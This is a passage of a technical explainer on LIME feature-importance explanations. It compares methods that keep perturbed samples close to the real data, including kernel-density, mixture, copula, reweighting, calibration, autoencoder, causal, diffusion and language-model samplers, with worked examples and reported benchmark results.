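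5. **Compare the coefficients.** Gruber's repeated runs are useful here. If an importance usually varies by 0.02 between runs, a change of 0.2 after the refit is unlikely to be sampling noise. Removing the same number of samples at random gives another baseline, because it shows how much the loss of data alone changes the fit.

In the simplified census example, refitting without the child graduates removes the reversal between the two trees. Both surrogates then assign $30,000 to each feature.

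*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes a softer correction called LIME+, which gives each sample an inlier score and multiplies the model's output by that score before fitting the surrogate. This may introduce its own error, because an implausible sample then looks like one for which the model predicts a low probability. Multiplying the kernel weight by the score instead would reduce the sample's influence without changing the model's output.

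The refit can fail for lack of samples. With five pairs of columns at a correlation of 0.95, only about 140 of LIME's 4,999 perturbed samples remain to fit ten coefficients. Drawing 50,000 samples would leave about 1,400. More samples would not help if two columns were identical. LIME's default ridge regression would still split the credit evenly between them, but that split would come from the ridge penalty rather than the model.

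Unchanged coefficients can also mislead. Suppose the two thermometers have a correlation of 0.999 and the model is linear with c = 3. The remaining samples still lie on the same plane, so the refit again gives importances of 4 and −3. In this case, the user has to explain several retrained models and compare the results. For the gradient-descent model of two identical columns described earlier, each importance varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

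After the flagged samples are removed, the remaining ones may still be far from the input being explained, which mattered in the spiral example. The user can check for this by refitting the surrogate model to the unflagged samples with a narrower kernel. If the importances change again, plausible but distant samples are part of the problem.

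## Sampling from real records and estimated densities

In the table with five correlated pairs, filtering out implausible samples left only about 140 of LIME's 4,999. A sampler that draws plausible rows from the start wastes far fewer queries. Several remedies need only the training table and ordinary statistics. Some sample closer to the instance, reuse real records, or estimate how the columns vary together. Others keep LIME's samples and correct their weights or the model's outputs.

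### Sampling closer to the instance

LIME draws samples widely and uses a kernel to give distant ones less weight. If the kernel is narrow, almost every sample contributes almost nothing to the fit. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculate this effect in *GLIME* for photographs, where LIME hides image segments at random. With 20 segments and a kernel width of 0.25, a sample that hides one segment has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one that hides ten has about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only two samples in 100,000 hide one segment or none. The weighted errors are so small that the ridge penalty outweighs them and pushes every coefficient towards zero.

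GLIME samples directly from the distribution q, LIME's sampling density multiplied by the kernel weight, instead of weighting the samples afterward. With unlimited samples, it would therefore give the same explanation as LIME. Tan and colleagues tested both methods on 100 ImageNet photographs by comparing the top 20 segments from different random seeds. LIME's overlap score was about 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement) even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400.

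However, an explanation can be stable without being informative. For photographs, this distribution keeps each segment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At a width of 0.25, the chance of hiding a given segment is about one in nine million, so 2,048 samples of a 20-segment photograph would almost certainly all be copies of the original. If the experiments drew from exactly this distribution, the explanation at that width was stable because it contained no information about individual segments.

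A second version of GLIME avoids this by adding Gaussian noise to the instance, and it applies directly to tabular data. It works like LIME's centred Gaussian sampler, but with an adjustable spread and no weights. With ten features, shrinking LIME's kernel to the thickness of a narrow ridge left the perturbed samples with an average weight of one ten-millionth. Drawing the samples directly from a Gaussian that narrow makes all of them usable. One can also sample directly from any kernel K that depends only on distance by picking a random direction and then a distance r with probability density proportional to K(r) · r^(p−1), where p is the number of features.

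Adding a small amount of independent noise to each feature can still produce unrealistic samples when the features are strongly correlated. For an instance at the mean of two standard normal features, with noise of 0.2 standard deviations, fewer than one sample in 1,000 falls outside the ellipse that holds 99 per cent of real rows when the correlation is 0.95. At a correlation of 0.999, 63 per cent do. If the columns are identical, practically every sample is off the manifold at any noise width, and the importances still contain the arbitrary constant c. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) makes the related criticism that GLIME and similar methods fix the sampling distribution in advance, so they can't use the results of early queries to choose later ones.

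### When the neighbourhood is too small

Very local explanations can also be empty. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest trained on the wine dataset. At a kernel width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. The dataset has 13 columns, so a typical sample from the centred Gaussian sampler would have a weight of about 10⁻²⁸². Only the instance itself had any meaningful weight, and LIME can't estimate a slope from a single point.

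s-LIME draws equally weighted samples from a Gaussian around the instance. As the Gaussian shrinks, the explanation's coefficients approach the gradient of the black-box model, which is a well-defined target if the model is smooth. The method was tested on models whose important features are known, by measuring recall, the share of those features that the explanation lists.

| Dataset | Black-box model | Recall, LIME | Recall, s-LIME |
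|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | logistic regression | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Compas | logistic regression | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes | decision tree | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Compas | decision tree | 0.65 | 0.66 |

This is a gain in correctness, but it provides little evidence about the effect of impossible samples. The gradient of a logistic regression points in the same direction everywhere, so off-manifold samples would not change the ranking of features in LIME's Gaussian modes.

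The tree results are more relevant to tables, where forests and boosted trees are common. A tree is flat between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that s-LIME therefore also gives zero coefficients when its neighbourhood is small enough, and they suggest widening it. A feature's importance can fall sharply as the neighbourhood narrows. If the nearest threshold is one standard deviation from the instance and the output jumps by J there, a cloud with a spread of 1 gives that feature an importance of 0.24J, while a spread of 0.2 gives 0.000007J. For a tree trained on strongly correlated columns, a round cloud wide enough to reach a threshold may be too wide to stay near the data.

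### Reusing training records

Real records are on the manifold by definition, and the simplest way to exploit this is to make no artificial samples at all. DLIME, which Cinquini and Guidotti included in their distance measurements, works roughly as follows, according to the survey by Knab and colleagues:

1. Divide the training records into groups by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups.
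2. Find the instance's nearest neighbours and use them to choose a group.
3. Run the black-box model on the records in that group.
4. Fit the surrogate to the outputs, using distances between records as weights.

DLIME has no random step, so it returns the same explanation every time. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) credits it with better stability than LIME for this reason, but that stability holds only for a fixed training set. A different training set would give different records, so DLIME still has sampling error, and repeated runs cannot reveal it. With LIME, the variation between runs gives the user some idea of the sampling error.

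The error in the surrogate's coefficients can be large. Suppose a group has 40 records and two columns with a correlation of 0.95, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the surrogate typically misses the model's output by e, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.51e. With 5,000 samples and independent columns, it would be about 0.014e. Many tables also have too few records. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, with 250 rows and 100 features, a group containing a third of the rows would have fewer records than coefficients.

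Tan and colleagues add that DLIME's explanations may not approximate the model well near the instance. A cluster can be wide, and the instance may be at its edge. So DLIME solves the off-manifold problem but can still make the non-local errors that LIME made in the test with six independent features.

### Drawing a boundary around the data

Another option is to use artificial samples but reject those outside the region the training data occupy. Before MeLIME, members of the same team tried this with an alpha-shape, a boundary that can follow curves and leave holes. In two dimensions, an alpha-shape starts as a mesh of triangles connecting the training points. Deleting every triangle whose circumscribed circle has a radius above a chosen value, α, leaves triangles that cover the places where points are close together.

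This suits the spiral well. The arms are about 6.3 units apart, so a triangle that bridges the gap has a circumscribed circle with a radius of about 3 or more. With α set to 1, no triangles would cover the gap, so LIME would discard every sample in it.

Botari and colleagues abandoned the approach because it does not scale to many features. In p dimensions the triangles become simplices with p + 1 corners, and in the worst case their number grows like n^(p/2) for n points when p is even. With 10,000 records and ten features, that is on the order of 10²⁰ simplices. If two columns are identical, an alpha-shape also has no volume and would reject practically every sample LIME draws.

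### Adding noise to nearby records

MeLIME replaces the boundary with a kernel density estimate, which approximates the data distribution by placing a small bump of probability on each training record. Its sampler, KDEGen, needs a radius r and a noise level h, and works like this:

1. Find all training records within distance r of the instance.
2. Pick one of them at random, each with the same probability.
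3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation h to get a new sample.
4. Repeat until there is a batch of samples, run the black-box model on them and fit the surrogate.
5. Add further batches and refit until the coefficients and the surrogate's error settle.

The radius keeps the samples local and the records keep them near the data. On the spiral, this combination ranked the right feature first.

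The noise is needed because copies of a few records would give the surrogate too little variety, but it also pushes samples off the manifold. Scott's rule, a common default, sets h to n^(−1/(p+4)) standard deviations. With 5,000 records, this is 0.24 for two features and 0.54 for ten. At a correlation of 0.95, real rows have a spread of only 0.22 across the ridge, so adding even the smaller amount of noise more than doubles the variance in that direction. If the noise is the same in every direction, the shares of samples outside the 99 per cent ellipses are as follows.

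| Table | Real rows | Kernel-density samples | LIME's global Gaussian samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1% | 6% | 51% |
| Five pairs | 5% | 82% | 97% |

Kernel-density sampling is therefore a large improvement with two features but a small one with ten. A smaller bandwidth h would help, but if h is too small, the samples are almost copies of the records and the method has the same shortage of data as DLIME.

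Finding real records within a radius r of the instance gets harder as the number of features grows. If the features are independent and the instance is at the mean, a radius of one standard deviation contains about 1,970 of 5,000 records with two features, but fewer than one on average with ten. Doubling the radius raises the ten-feature count to about 260 but makes the neighbourhood less local.

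Botari and colleagues accept that KDEGen can be ineffective with many features and offer a second version, KDEPCAGen. KDEPCAGen uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the data vary most. It keeps the top few, samples in that smaller space, and maps the new points back with the discarded directions set to zero.

For the five correlated pairs, the top five directions run along the five ridges and account for 97.5 per cent of the variance. Sampling only in those directions puts every sample on a ridge's centre line. This removes the off-manifold samples, but it also removes all variation in the difference between paired columns. A model that depends on that difference, as in the sensor-noise example, would return the same output for every sample, and both columns would get zero importance. In the real data the difference has a standard deviation of 0.32, which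 is enough for training to determine its effect. PCA also finds only flat surfaces, so it cannot help with a spiral.

Botari and colleagues applied KDEPCAGen to the iris flower described earlier. A linear surrogate and a small decision tree both ranked the two petal measurements as most important, but LIME had come close to that ranking too. The clear improvement was a smaller gap between the surrogate's and the forest's predictions for the flower itself. A smaller neighbourhood would tend to produce this gain in fidelity at a single point even without a better estimate of the data distribution.

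### Fitting mixtures of Gaussians

The kernel-density sampler spreads its noise equally in all directions. A Gaussian mixture can instead learn the direction of each ridge. It describes the data distribution as a weighted sum of K normal distributions, called components:

p(x) = Σ w_k · N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

GMM-LIME fits a Gaussian mixture to the training data, in which each component has a weight w_k, a mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ_k. It then finds the component the instance belongs to and draws the perturbed samples from it. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* describes the method's aim as better local approximation and stability.

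With full covariance matrices, one component would reproduce the five correlated pairs almost exactly, and about 5 per cent of samples would fall outside an ellipse, as with real rows. On a curved manifold like the spiral, several long, thin components can each cover a short stretch of an arm.

The drawback is the number of quantities to estimate. With p features, each component has p means and p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances. That is 65 quantities for ten features and 4,464 for 93, the average in the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues. Using diagonal matrices reduces the 4,464 to 186, but it makes the columns within a component independent again, which was the original problem.

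Sampling from a component also centres the samples on the component's mean, not on the instance. An applicant at the edge of a cluster would get an explanation of the typical applicant in it. LIME's global Gaussian mode has the same fault on a larger scale. A user could correct this by weighting the samples by their distance from the instance, or by moving the component's centre to the instance. Moving the centre would again risk sampling away from the data if the manifold is curved.

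### Separating the columns from their dependence

A mixture of Gaussians handles skewed columns such as income poorly, because it needs extra components just to reproduce one column's shape. A Gaussian copula avoids this by treating the shape of each column and the dependence between columns separately. Borgonovo and colleagues use one to measure global importance, meaning a feature's importance across the whole dataset. To replace column j with plausible new values, they:

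1. convert every column to normal scores, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96;
2. predict the score in column j from the scores in all other columns;
3. shuffle the prediction errors between rows and add them back to the predictions;
4. convert the new scores back to the column's original units.

For two columns whose scores have correlation ρ, the first column's new score is ρ·z₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), where z₂ is the second column's score. When ρ is 0.95, that standard deviation is 0.31, so the first column's value can change only a little once the second is known. Borgonovo and colleagues proved that the new rows follow the data distribution if a Gaussian copula describes it correctly.

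A test of copula sampling used Hooker and Mentch's weighted sum of ten features, two of them correlated at 0.9. The correct importance of those two was 0.033, compared with 0.176 for three uncorrelated features with the same coefficient. Ordinary shuffling left the pair's importance close to 0.167, its value without correlation, in linear models and neural networks, and raised it in random forests. Copula sampling came close to the correct values for linear models and networks, with more variation for forests. "Correct" here means the importance of information that no other column contains, which is also what the copula method estimates, whereas a user who wants the model's coefficients would consider 0.167 correct.

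The same study trained models on the Boston housing data to predict house prices in thousands of dollars. For a linear regression that included products of features, shuffling the column for large residential lots raised the squared error by about 220. With copula sampling, the increase was 0.72. The regression was accurate on test data, with an R² of 0.92, but the products led to extreme predictions for impossible rows. The random forest was much less affected, which fits Gruber's remark that common models rarely give very bad predictions where data are sparse.

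Results from a second sampler in the study give reason to doubt the figure of 0.72. This sampler also converts columns to normal scores, but then creates knockoffs, which are artificial columns that keep the original correlations. Borgonovo and colleagues show that both samplers should give the same importance if the copula assumption holds. For the lot-size column, the knockoff figure was 54, which suggests that the assumption fails for this column or that the estimates are poor. Most districts have a value of zero in this column, and hundreds of tied values have no natural order to convert into scores.

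Adapting the copula to LIME would be simple. One could convert the instance to normal scores, add noise with the same correlations as the training scores, and convert the results back. This would require 45 correlations for ten features and 4,278 for 93. None of the studies described here has tested this method on local explanations.

A Gaussian copula would also make impossible combinations rarer without ruling them out, because it gives some probability to every combination unless the columns are perfectly correlated. In the census example, drawing each column independently produced 225 samples out of 5,000 with an age under fifteen and at least fifteen years of schooling. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 would still produce about 54.

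### Scoring the samples LIME already has

All the samplers so far change the inputs that LIME sends to the black-box model. LIME+ keeps those inputs and multiplies the model's outputs by an inlier score. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, the score depends on how closely a perturbed image's features match those of a known class. The original photograph scores 1 and a completely grey image scores 0.

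The reasoning comes from the rule for joint probabilities:

P(class and in-distribution | z) = P(in-distribution | z) · P(class | in-distribution, z)

Multiplying the model's outputs by a typicality score gives a legitimate quantity, but a surrogate fitted to it partly explains which samples are typical. Suppose a model returns 0.8 for everyone in the simplified census, so all importances should be zero. If child graduates score 0 and everyone else scores 1, the adjusted outputs are 0 for child graduates and 0.8 for the other three groups. A linear surrogate fitted to the four groups equally gives being an adult an importance of 0.4 and having a degree an importance of −0.4. Multiplying the sample weights by the score instead would remove the child graduates, leave three outputs of 0.8, and give the correct importances of zero.

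The evidence for LIME+ is inconclusive. The study reports computational measures for two other explanation methods, but for LIME it offers only example images and a user study. The 39 participants judged ten images chosen from those where the explanations visibly differed. They preferred LIME+, though by a smaller margin than for the other two methods. Their preferences do not show whether the model used the highlighted regions, because people can judge only whether a region looks sensible.

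Weighting the samples has its own limit. The ideal weight is the density of real rows at z divided by the density of LIME's samples there, which the classifier test described earlier can estimate. With these weights, the fit behaves as if the samples had come from the data distribution, but a few samples may carry most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ weight)² / Σ weight²

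If the data contain k independent pairs of features, each with correlation ρ, correcting the weights of n samples from LIME's global Gaussian sampler leaves an effective sample size of about n(1 − ρ²)^k, before applying the kernel weight. At a correlation of 0.95, LIME's 4,999 samples have an effective size of about 490 for one pair. For five pairs, the formula gives 0.04, so in practice one or two samples determine the explanation. Correcting the weights therefore helps with mild problems, but drawing new samples is better for severe ones.

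### Recalibrating the model's outputs

When an explanation method replaces features with placeholder values, a classifier's predictions may shift towards one class. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a brain-scan classifier that correctly detects a tumour but predicts "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are masked, although the tumour is still visible. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on original and altered inputs.

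Their method, MCal, leaves the model alone and transforms its logits, the raw class scores behind the probabilities. If the model returns the vector of logits ℓ for an altered input, MCal replaces it with

Wℓ + b

The method chooses the matrix W and the vector b so that predictions on altered inputs match the model's predictions on the originals as closely as possible. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no false optima where training could get stuck. Fitting a separate correction for each share of replaced features gave the best results.

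On one medical table, MCal reduced the bias of a boosted-tree model from 0.10 to 0.00002, while retraining on altered inputs reduced it to about 0.006. Boosted trees of this kind accept blank values, so a feature can also be removed by leaving it blank, but this made the bias worse on two of the three tables.

These figures show that MCal restores the overall balance of predictions, but not that it corrects the output for any particular impossible row. In a two-class model with a single score ℓ, the log-odds, using one correction for all samples turns ℓ into aℓ + b. If LIME explains the log-odds, this multiplies every importance by a and leaves the ranking unchanged. The two census trees would still have opposite rankings, because the correction depends only on the model's score, not on whether the row describes a child graduate. Separate corrections for different shares of replaced features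 can change a ranking, but they still treat possible and impossible rows alike.

MCal may also overcorrect, because it is trained to give altered inputs the original prediction even when the alteration removed the feature that justified it. Sridhar and colleagues did find that calibration improved LIME explanations of brain scans, since the top-ranked features were more often sufficient to preserve the model's confidence, but they did not report this result for tables.

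### Choosing between the methods

The best choice depends mainly on how many records there are for each feature and whether all the columns are numerical.

| Method | Data needed | Many features | Mixed data types | Instance in a sparse region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small round cloud | scale of each column | easy to sample, but leaves thin manifolds | numbers only | works, with no check on plausibility |
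| DLIME | many records per cluster | too few records per coefficient | keeps real combinations | relies on distant records |
| Alpha-shape | dense records | impractical | numbers only | rejects most samples |
| Kernel density | records within r | noise swamps the structure | noise breaks category codes | few or no records to copy |
| Gaussian mixture | many records per component | covariances multiply | numbers only | samples near the component's centre |
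| Gaussian copula | enough records to estimate correlations | correlations multiply | awkward with ties and unordered categories | depends on the assumed dependence |
| Sample weights | records to train a classifier | a few samples dominate | suits any type the classifier accepts | few samples keep their weight |
| MCal | outputs for original and altered inputs | size depends on the number of classes | any | same correction as everywhere else |

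Every method that adds noise handles categorical columns poorly. If a table codes occupations as whole numbers, KDEGen will produce an occupation of 2.7, just as LIME does with an undeclared category. One workaround is to copy the categorical values from a real record and add noise only to its numerical columns. The categories are then consistent with each other, but the noise can still make a number inconsistent with a category.

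Where the table has few records, no sampling method can make up for the missing data. For the forty-year-old with twenty-six years of schooling, KDEGen might find no record within r, and widening r would bring in people with ordinary careers. A mixture or copula would still return samples, but they would be based on a pattern learned from other people. The user would not know this unless the software reported how many real records were nearby.

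Few of the reported gains concern correctness. MeLIME corrected the ranking for one instance on the spiral, and sampling from the true distribution reduced the error in the coefficients for Upadhyay and colleagues' loan applicants by about a fifth. s-LIME's higher recall came from models in which off-manifold samples should not affect the ranking, and the copula succeeded on global importance. DLIME improved stability, GLIME improved both stability and fidelity, and KDEPCAGen improved fidelity on the iris flower. Ten people also rated GLIME's explanations of photographs above LIME's, by 3.37 to 2.96 on a five-point scale for correct predictions, but they were judging how well the explanations matched their intuition.

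These numbers are hard to compare across studies. Knab and colleagues found that about half of the LIME variants they surveyed had no public code, and that many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME. A fair test would run the samplers on the same models, with known correct explanations, and include a control that samples equally in all directions around the instance with the same overall spread. Without that control, an improvement could come entirely from sampling closer to the instance rather than from following the data distribution.

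## Sampling with generative models

Kernel-density sampling worked for two features but not for ten, because it adds noise in every direction while real data vary in only some. A generative model learns those directions from the training data, even when they curve, and produces new rows along them. Using one changes only LIME's sampling step.

### Moving through a latent space

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a row into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the row from that code. Principal component analysis does the same job with flat surfaces, whereas an autoencoder can follow a bend. After training one on the table, a user can explain a prediction in five steps:

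1. Encode the instance.
2. Add random noise to its code, many times over.
3. Decode each new code into a complete row.
4. Run the black-box model on the decoded rows.
5. Fit the surrogate to the outputs.

On the spiral, a perfect autoencoder would need only one number, the angle θ. The instance (0, 8) has a code of about 7.85. Codes of 7.65 and 8.05 decode to roughly (1.5, 7.5) and (−1.6, 7.9). Both points are on the same arm, so no sample falls in the empty gap below.

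*ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019), an early variant, uses an autoencoder but still draws its samples from a Gaussian. It draws a large set once and encodes all of them. For each explanation, it measures distances between codes instead of rows, drops the distant samples and weights the rest. The inputs it sends to the model can be as far off the manifold as LIME's.

The new distance can give impossible samples more weight than LIME's ordinary distance does. ALIME's autoencoder learns to rebuild clean rows from slightly noisy ones. For two thermometers that always agree, the natural one-number code is the average of the two readings, because averaging cancels part of the noise. If the instance is (0, 0), the impossible sample (1.5, −1.5) has the same code and gets full weight, whereas LIME's distance would have reduced its weight.

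Shankaranarayana and Runje tested ALIME on three medical tables with 155 to 699 patients each. Its surrogates fitted better than LIME's and varied less between runs, but neither result shows whether the samples are plausible. *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME* (Ranjbar and Safabakhsh, 2022) kept ALIME's weighting and replaced the linear surrogate with a decision tree.

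ALIME generates new rows, with good reason, rather than reusing training records as DLIME does. An overfitted model may have memorised the answers for its training records, so its outputs for them can differ from its outputs for new people. Generated rows avoid this problem if they are close to the training data without copying it.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is better suited to generating such rows. Its encoder returns a normal distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal. As a result, nearby codes tend to decode to similar rows. Botari and colleagues' MeLIME includes a VAE sampler that adds uniform noise between −r and r to each number in the instance's code. They tested it only on images of handwritten digits and used kernel density estimation for tabular data.

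Schockaert, Macher and Schmitz (2020), in *VAE-LIME*, applied the idea to a model that predicts the temperature of hot metal from a blast furnace, where many sensor readings rise and fall together. They draw codes from a Gaussian around the instance's code, weight them by closeness and decode them. Over 50 predictions, their surrogate matched the black-box model more closely at the instance than LIME's did. It also had a lower error and a higher R², but they measured these on each method's own samples. They acknowledge that a proper conclusion needs an absolute reference, and propose testing the method on interpretable models.

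Realistic samples also make the regression coefficients harder to determine. If the latent code has two numbers and the table has ten columns, the decoded rows near an instance vary in only about two directions. Many different sets of ten coefficients fit these rows almost equally well, and the regression software or a slight curve in the decoder determines which set the user sees. *VAE-LIME* uses an ordinary weighted regression to rank the ten most important furnace variables, so some of that ranking may be arbitrary even though the surrogate fits well.

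### Following a causal graph

CALIME, Cinquini and Guidotti's causal sampler, explicitly models the dependencies between columns. In their motivating example, a 24-year-old is refused a loan. LIME might attribute the refusal to her low education after querying the model about a 24-year-old with a doctorate and a slightly higher income, a combination that ignores the effect of age on education.

CALIME first runs a causal discovery algorithm on real rows to get a graph with arrows from causes to effects. It then fits a distribution to each column with no incoming arrow, and a regression that predicts each other column from its causes. To make a sample, it copies the instance, draws new values for a few of the columns without causes, and uses the regressions to update the columns that depend on them. For example, education changes if age changes and otherwise stays the same.

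This keeps the columns consistent on average, but it works poorly for unusual people. For example, if the forty-year-old with 26 years of schooling has her age changed to 41, the regression returns typical schooling for that age, perhaps 13 years. Adding one year to her age has halved her schooling, and the surrogate is fitted to the combined effect of both changes.

The discovery algorithm assumes that no unmeasured cause affects two columns, that no column influences itself through a loop, and that data collection introduced no selection bias. It also needs continuous columns. If it misses an arrow between two columns, CALIME samples them independently, as LIME does.

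*Position* (2026), which argues that explainable AI is really a causal problem, also attributes LIME's off-manifold samples to ignoring the causal graph. But a sampler can avoid impossible rows without modeling causes. If age and schooling are correlated, it can reproduce the correlation without specifying which one influences the other.

### Flows and diffusion models

The most thorough study of newer generators is on photographs. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, presented at the xAI 2025 conference, replace LIME's greyed-out patches with complete new images. They want a sampler to meet three aims:

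- **Distribution alignment:** if the original image is realistic, its altered versions should be too.
- **Diversity:** the samples should differ in many ways and reach the nearby boundaries between classes.
- **Locality:** they should stay close enough to the original to say something about its prediction.

A sampler that returned the original image every time would be perfectly realistic and perfectly local, but the surrogate would learn nothing from it. Reaching other classes usually takes larger changes, which make the samples less local. Diversity can also conflict with realism when the data distribution is so narrow that realistic samples can vary in only a couple of directions, as in the extreme case of the two thermometers.

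POMELO's first sampler uses a normalising flow, a neural network that converts images into codes and back without any loss. Training arranges the codes so that they follow a normal distribution. To alter an image with code z, the sampler draws a random code z* and mixes the two:

z̃ = (1 − λ)·z + λ·z*

It draws a separate λ for each number in the code, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A typical sample is therefore about halfway to a random face, so the neighbourhood is large.

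The second sampler uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. Ademi and colleagues use a version that can run backwards, from an image to the noise that would produce it. They convert the original to noise in 50 steps, then denoise it with a small amount of fresh randomness at each step, so each run produces a slightly different face. For comparison, they built an in-painting sampler, which uses the diffusion model to fill in selected segments and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

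Since the first two samplers can change every part of an image at once, LIME's coding of segments as on or off no longer works. POMELO gives each segment a score between 0 and 1:

rᵢ = 1 − D(x[sᵢ], x̃[sᵢ]) / max over v of D(x[sᵢ], v)

Here x[sᵢ] is segment i of the original image, x̃[sᵢ] is the same segment in the altered image, and D adds up the differences between their pixels. The denominator is the largest possible difference. An unchanged segment scores 1, and the surrogate is a linear model that takes these scores as inputs.

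The formula measures how far a segment has moved but not in which direction. That is tolerable for photographs, where most large changes to a blond person's hair make "blond" less likely, but it would be a serious flaw for tables. Suppose the model's output is age, and the samples are spread evenly on both sides of the instance's age. A person five years older and one five years younger get the same score, so their effects cancel and age gets an importance of zero. An adaptation of POMELO to tables should give the surrogate the actual values.

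Ademi and colleagues tested the samplers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with a classifier that predicts hair colour and is right 91 per cent of the time. They measured distribution alignment by passing each image through a neural network and computing a Mahalanobis score from the network's internal features. A lower score means the image is closer to the training data.

| Images | Mahalanobis score |
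|---|---|
| Flow samples | 398 |
| Real portraits not used in training | 413 |
| Diffusion samples | 415 |
| In-painted samples | 418 |
| Segments filled with their average colour | 423 |
| Blurred segments | 496 |
| Grey segments | 611 |
| Unrelated photographs (CIFAR-10) | 640 |
| Black segments | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

Filling segments with grey puts an image about as far from the data as a photograph of a different subject, and filling them with black puts it farther. But filling each segment with its average colour scores almost as well as diffusion and needs no generator. The score can only detect what the network's features represent, so a visibly patchy face may still score well.

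The flow samples scored better than real portraits, which isn't a good sign. Each number in the code has a variance of 1 across real faces, but mixing two independent codes as above reduces it to 0.68 on average. The mixed codes therefore lie closer to the centre of the distribution and probably decode to faces more ordinary than real ones.

Diffusion gave the most diverse samples, with a score of 1.48. Diversity here is the entropy of the classes the classifier predicts for the samples, so it is highest when the predictions are spread evenly over hair colours. Blacking out segments biased the predictions towards black hair, so an explanation built on those samples partly describes the colour of the patches.

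Explanations from the flow sampler overlapped most with the hair regions that people had marked, although a classifier doesn't have to rely on the regions people would. Filling with the average colour gave explanations roughly ten times as stable as those from the neural samplers, and blurring gave explanations about three times as stable. Black patches gave the least stable explanations.

Making 1,000 samples on a graphics card took about 5 seconds with the flow and 35 with diffusion, compared with 2 seconds for LIME's usual patches. The generators' running time doesn't grow with the number of segments, and a user can reuse one set of samples for several segmentations of the same image.

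### Rewriting text instead of deleting words

For text, a language model can serve as the generator. *LIME-LLM*, from January 2026, starts like LIME by choosing which words to keep. It then prompts a language model to fill the gaps without changing the kept words. The surrogate therefore still trains on ones and zeros, but the classifier receives complete sentences instead of fragments like "movie bad".

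Each explanation uses 20 rewrites. The language model chooses words meant to preserve the predicted label in half of them and to change it in the other half. Each choice of words to keep produces exactly one rewrite. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets the language model paraphrase freely, which can change grammar, tone and vocabulary together and make it hard to tell which change mattered.

The test used 50 texts from each of three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). People marked the words that justified each label. The table gives each method's AUROC for ranking marked words above unmarked ones.

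| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM ranks first on all three datasets, ahead of even Integrated Gradients, which has access to the classifier's internals. On a second measure that gives more weight to precision, Integrated Gradients leads on SST-2 and, by a small margin, on HateXplain.

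LIME's scores look odd, though. A random ranking would score about 0.5, but LIME scored 0.255 on CoLA. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 there and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's results. LIME's weights evidently contained information about the right words but ranked them in reverse, which may be due to how the test handled the weights' signs rather than any harm from broken sentences. The reported 135 per cent improvement on CoLA is therefore weak evidence that fluent samples help.

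To change the label, LIME-LLM tends to replace words that already seem important, such as strong expressions of sentiment. People often mark the same words, so some of the agreement with human annotations may come from the choice of words to replace rather than from the classifier's outputs. Twenty rewrites also cannot determine a separate coefficient for every word of a longer sentence without further assumptions.

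### Generators for tables

The tests of POMELO and LIME-LLM provide little evidence about tabular data, where a generator has to handle categories, exact sums and small samples. Little recent work covers tabular data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, from March 2026, lists the main LIME variants, including the kernel-density and mixture samplers, but none that uses a flow or diffusion model.

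*ABLE* tested CALIME on six tables, with three neural networks for each.

| Average over 18 models | LIME | CALIME |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.502 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of the top five features after a small change to the instance | 0.878 | 0.435 |
| Seconds per explanation | 0.1 to 0.2 | 52 to 65 |

CALIME had the higher average R², but it fitted better than LIME for nine of the 18 models, worse for eight and equally well for one. It fitted better on breast tumours, mushrooms and forest cover, and worse on credit default and adult income, two of the tables most like the loan example that motivated it. This may be partly because several of these tables consist mostly of categorical data, which *ABLE* converted to numbers and CALIME was not built to handle.

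An overlap of 0.435 means the two lists of five features typically shared about three. Cinquini and Guidotti found CALIME more stable than LIME on their own continuous tables, so its stability seems to depend on the data or on the measure. The running time is easier to fix. The causal graph depends only on the table, so a user could compute it once for all explanations.

Cinquini and Guidotti compared CALIME with F-LIME, which draws its samples from a generative adversarial network, a generator trained to fool a second network that is trained to spot fakes. They warn that such generators can learn how columns depend on each other but do not guarantee that new rows follow those dependencies. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) adapts diffusion to tables by representing categories as continuous vectors during generation, which avoids querying the model with meaningless values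 such as occupation 2.7. The method uses the classifier's gradients, which LIME doesn't have, to generate altered rows that change a prediction. The generator could supply samples for LIME without using those gradients, but the paper's tests on four tables concern altered predictions, not feature importances.

### When the generator is wrong

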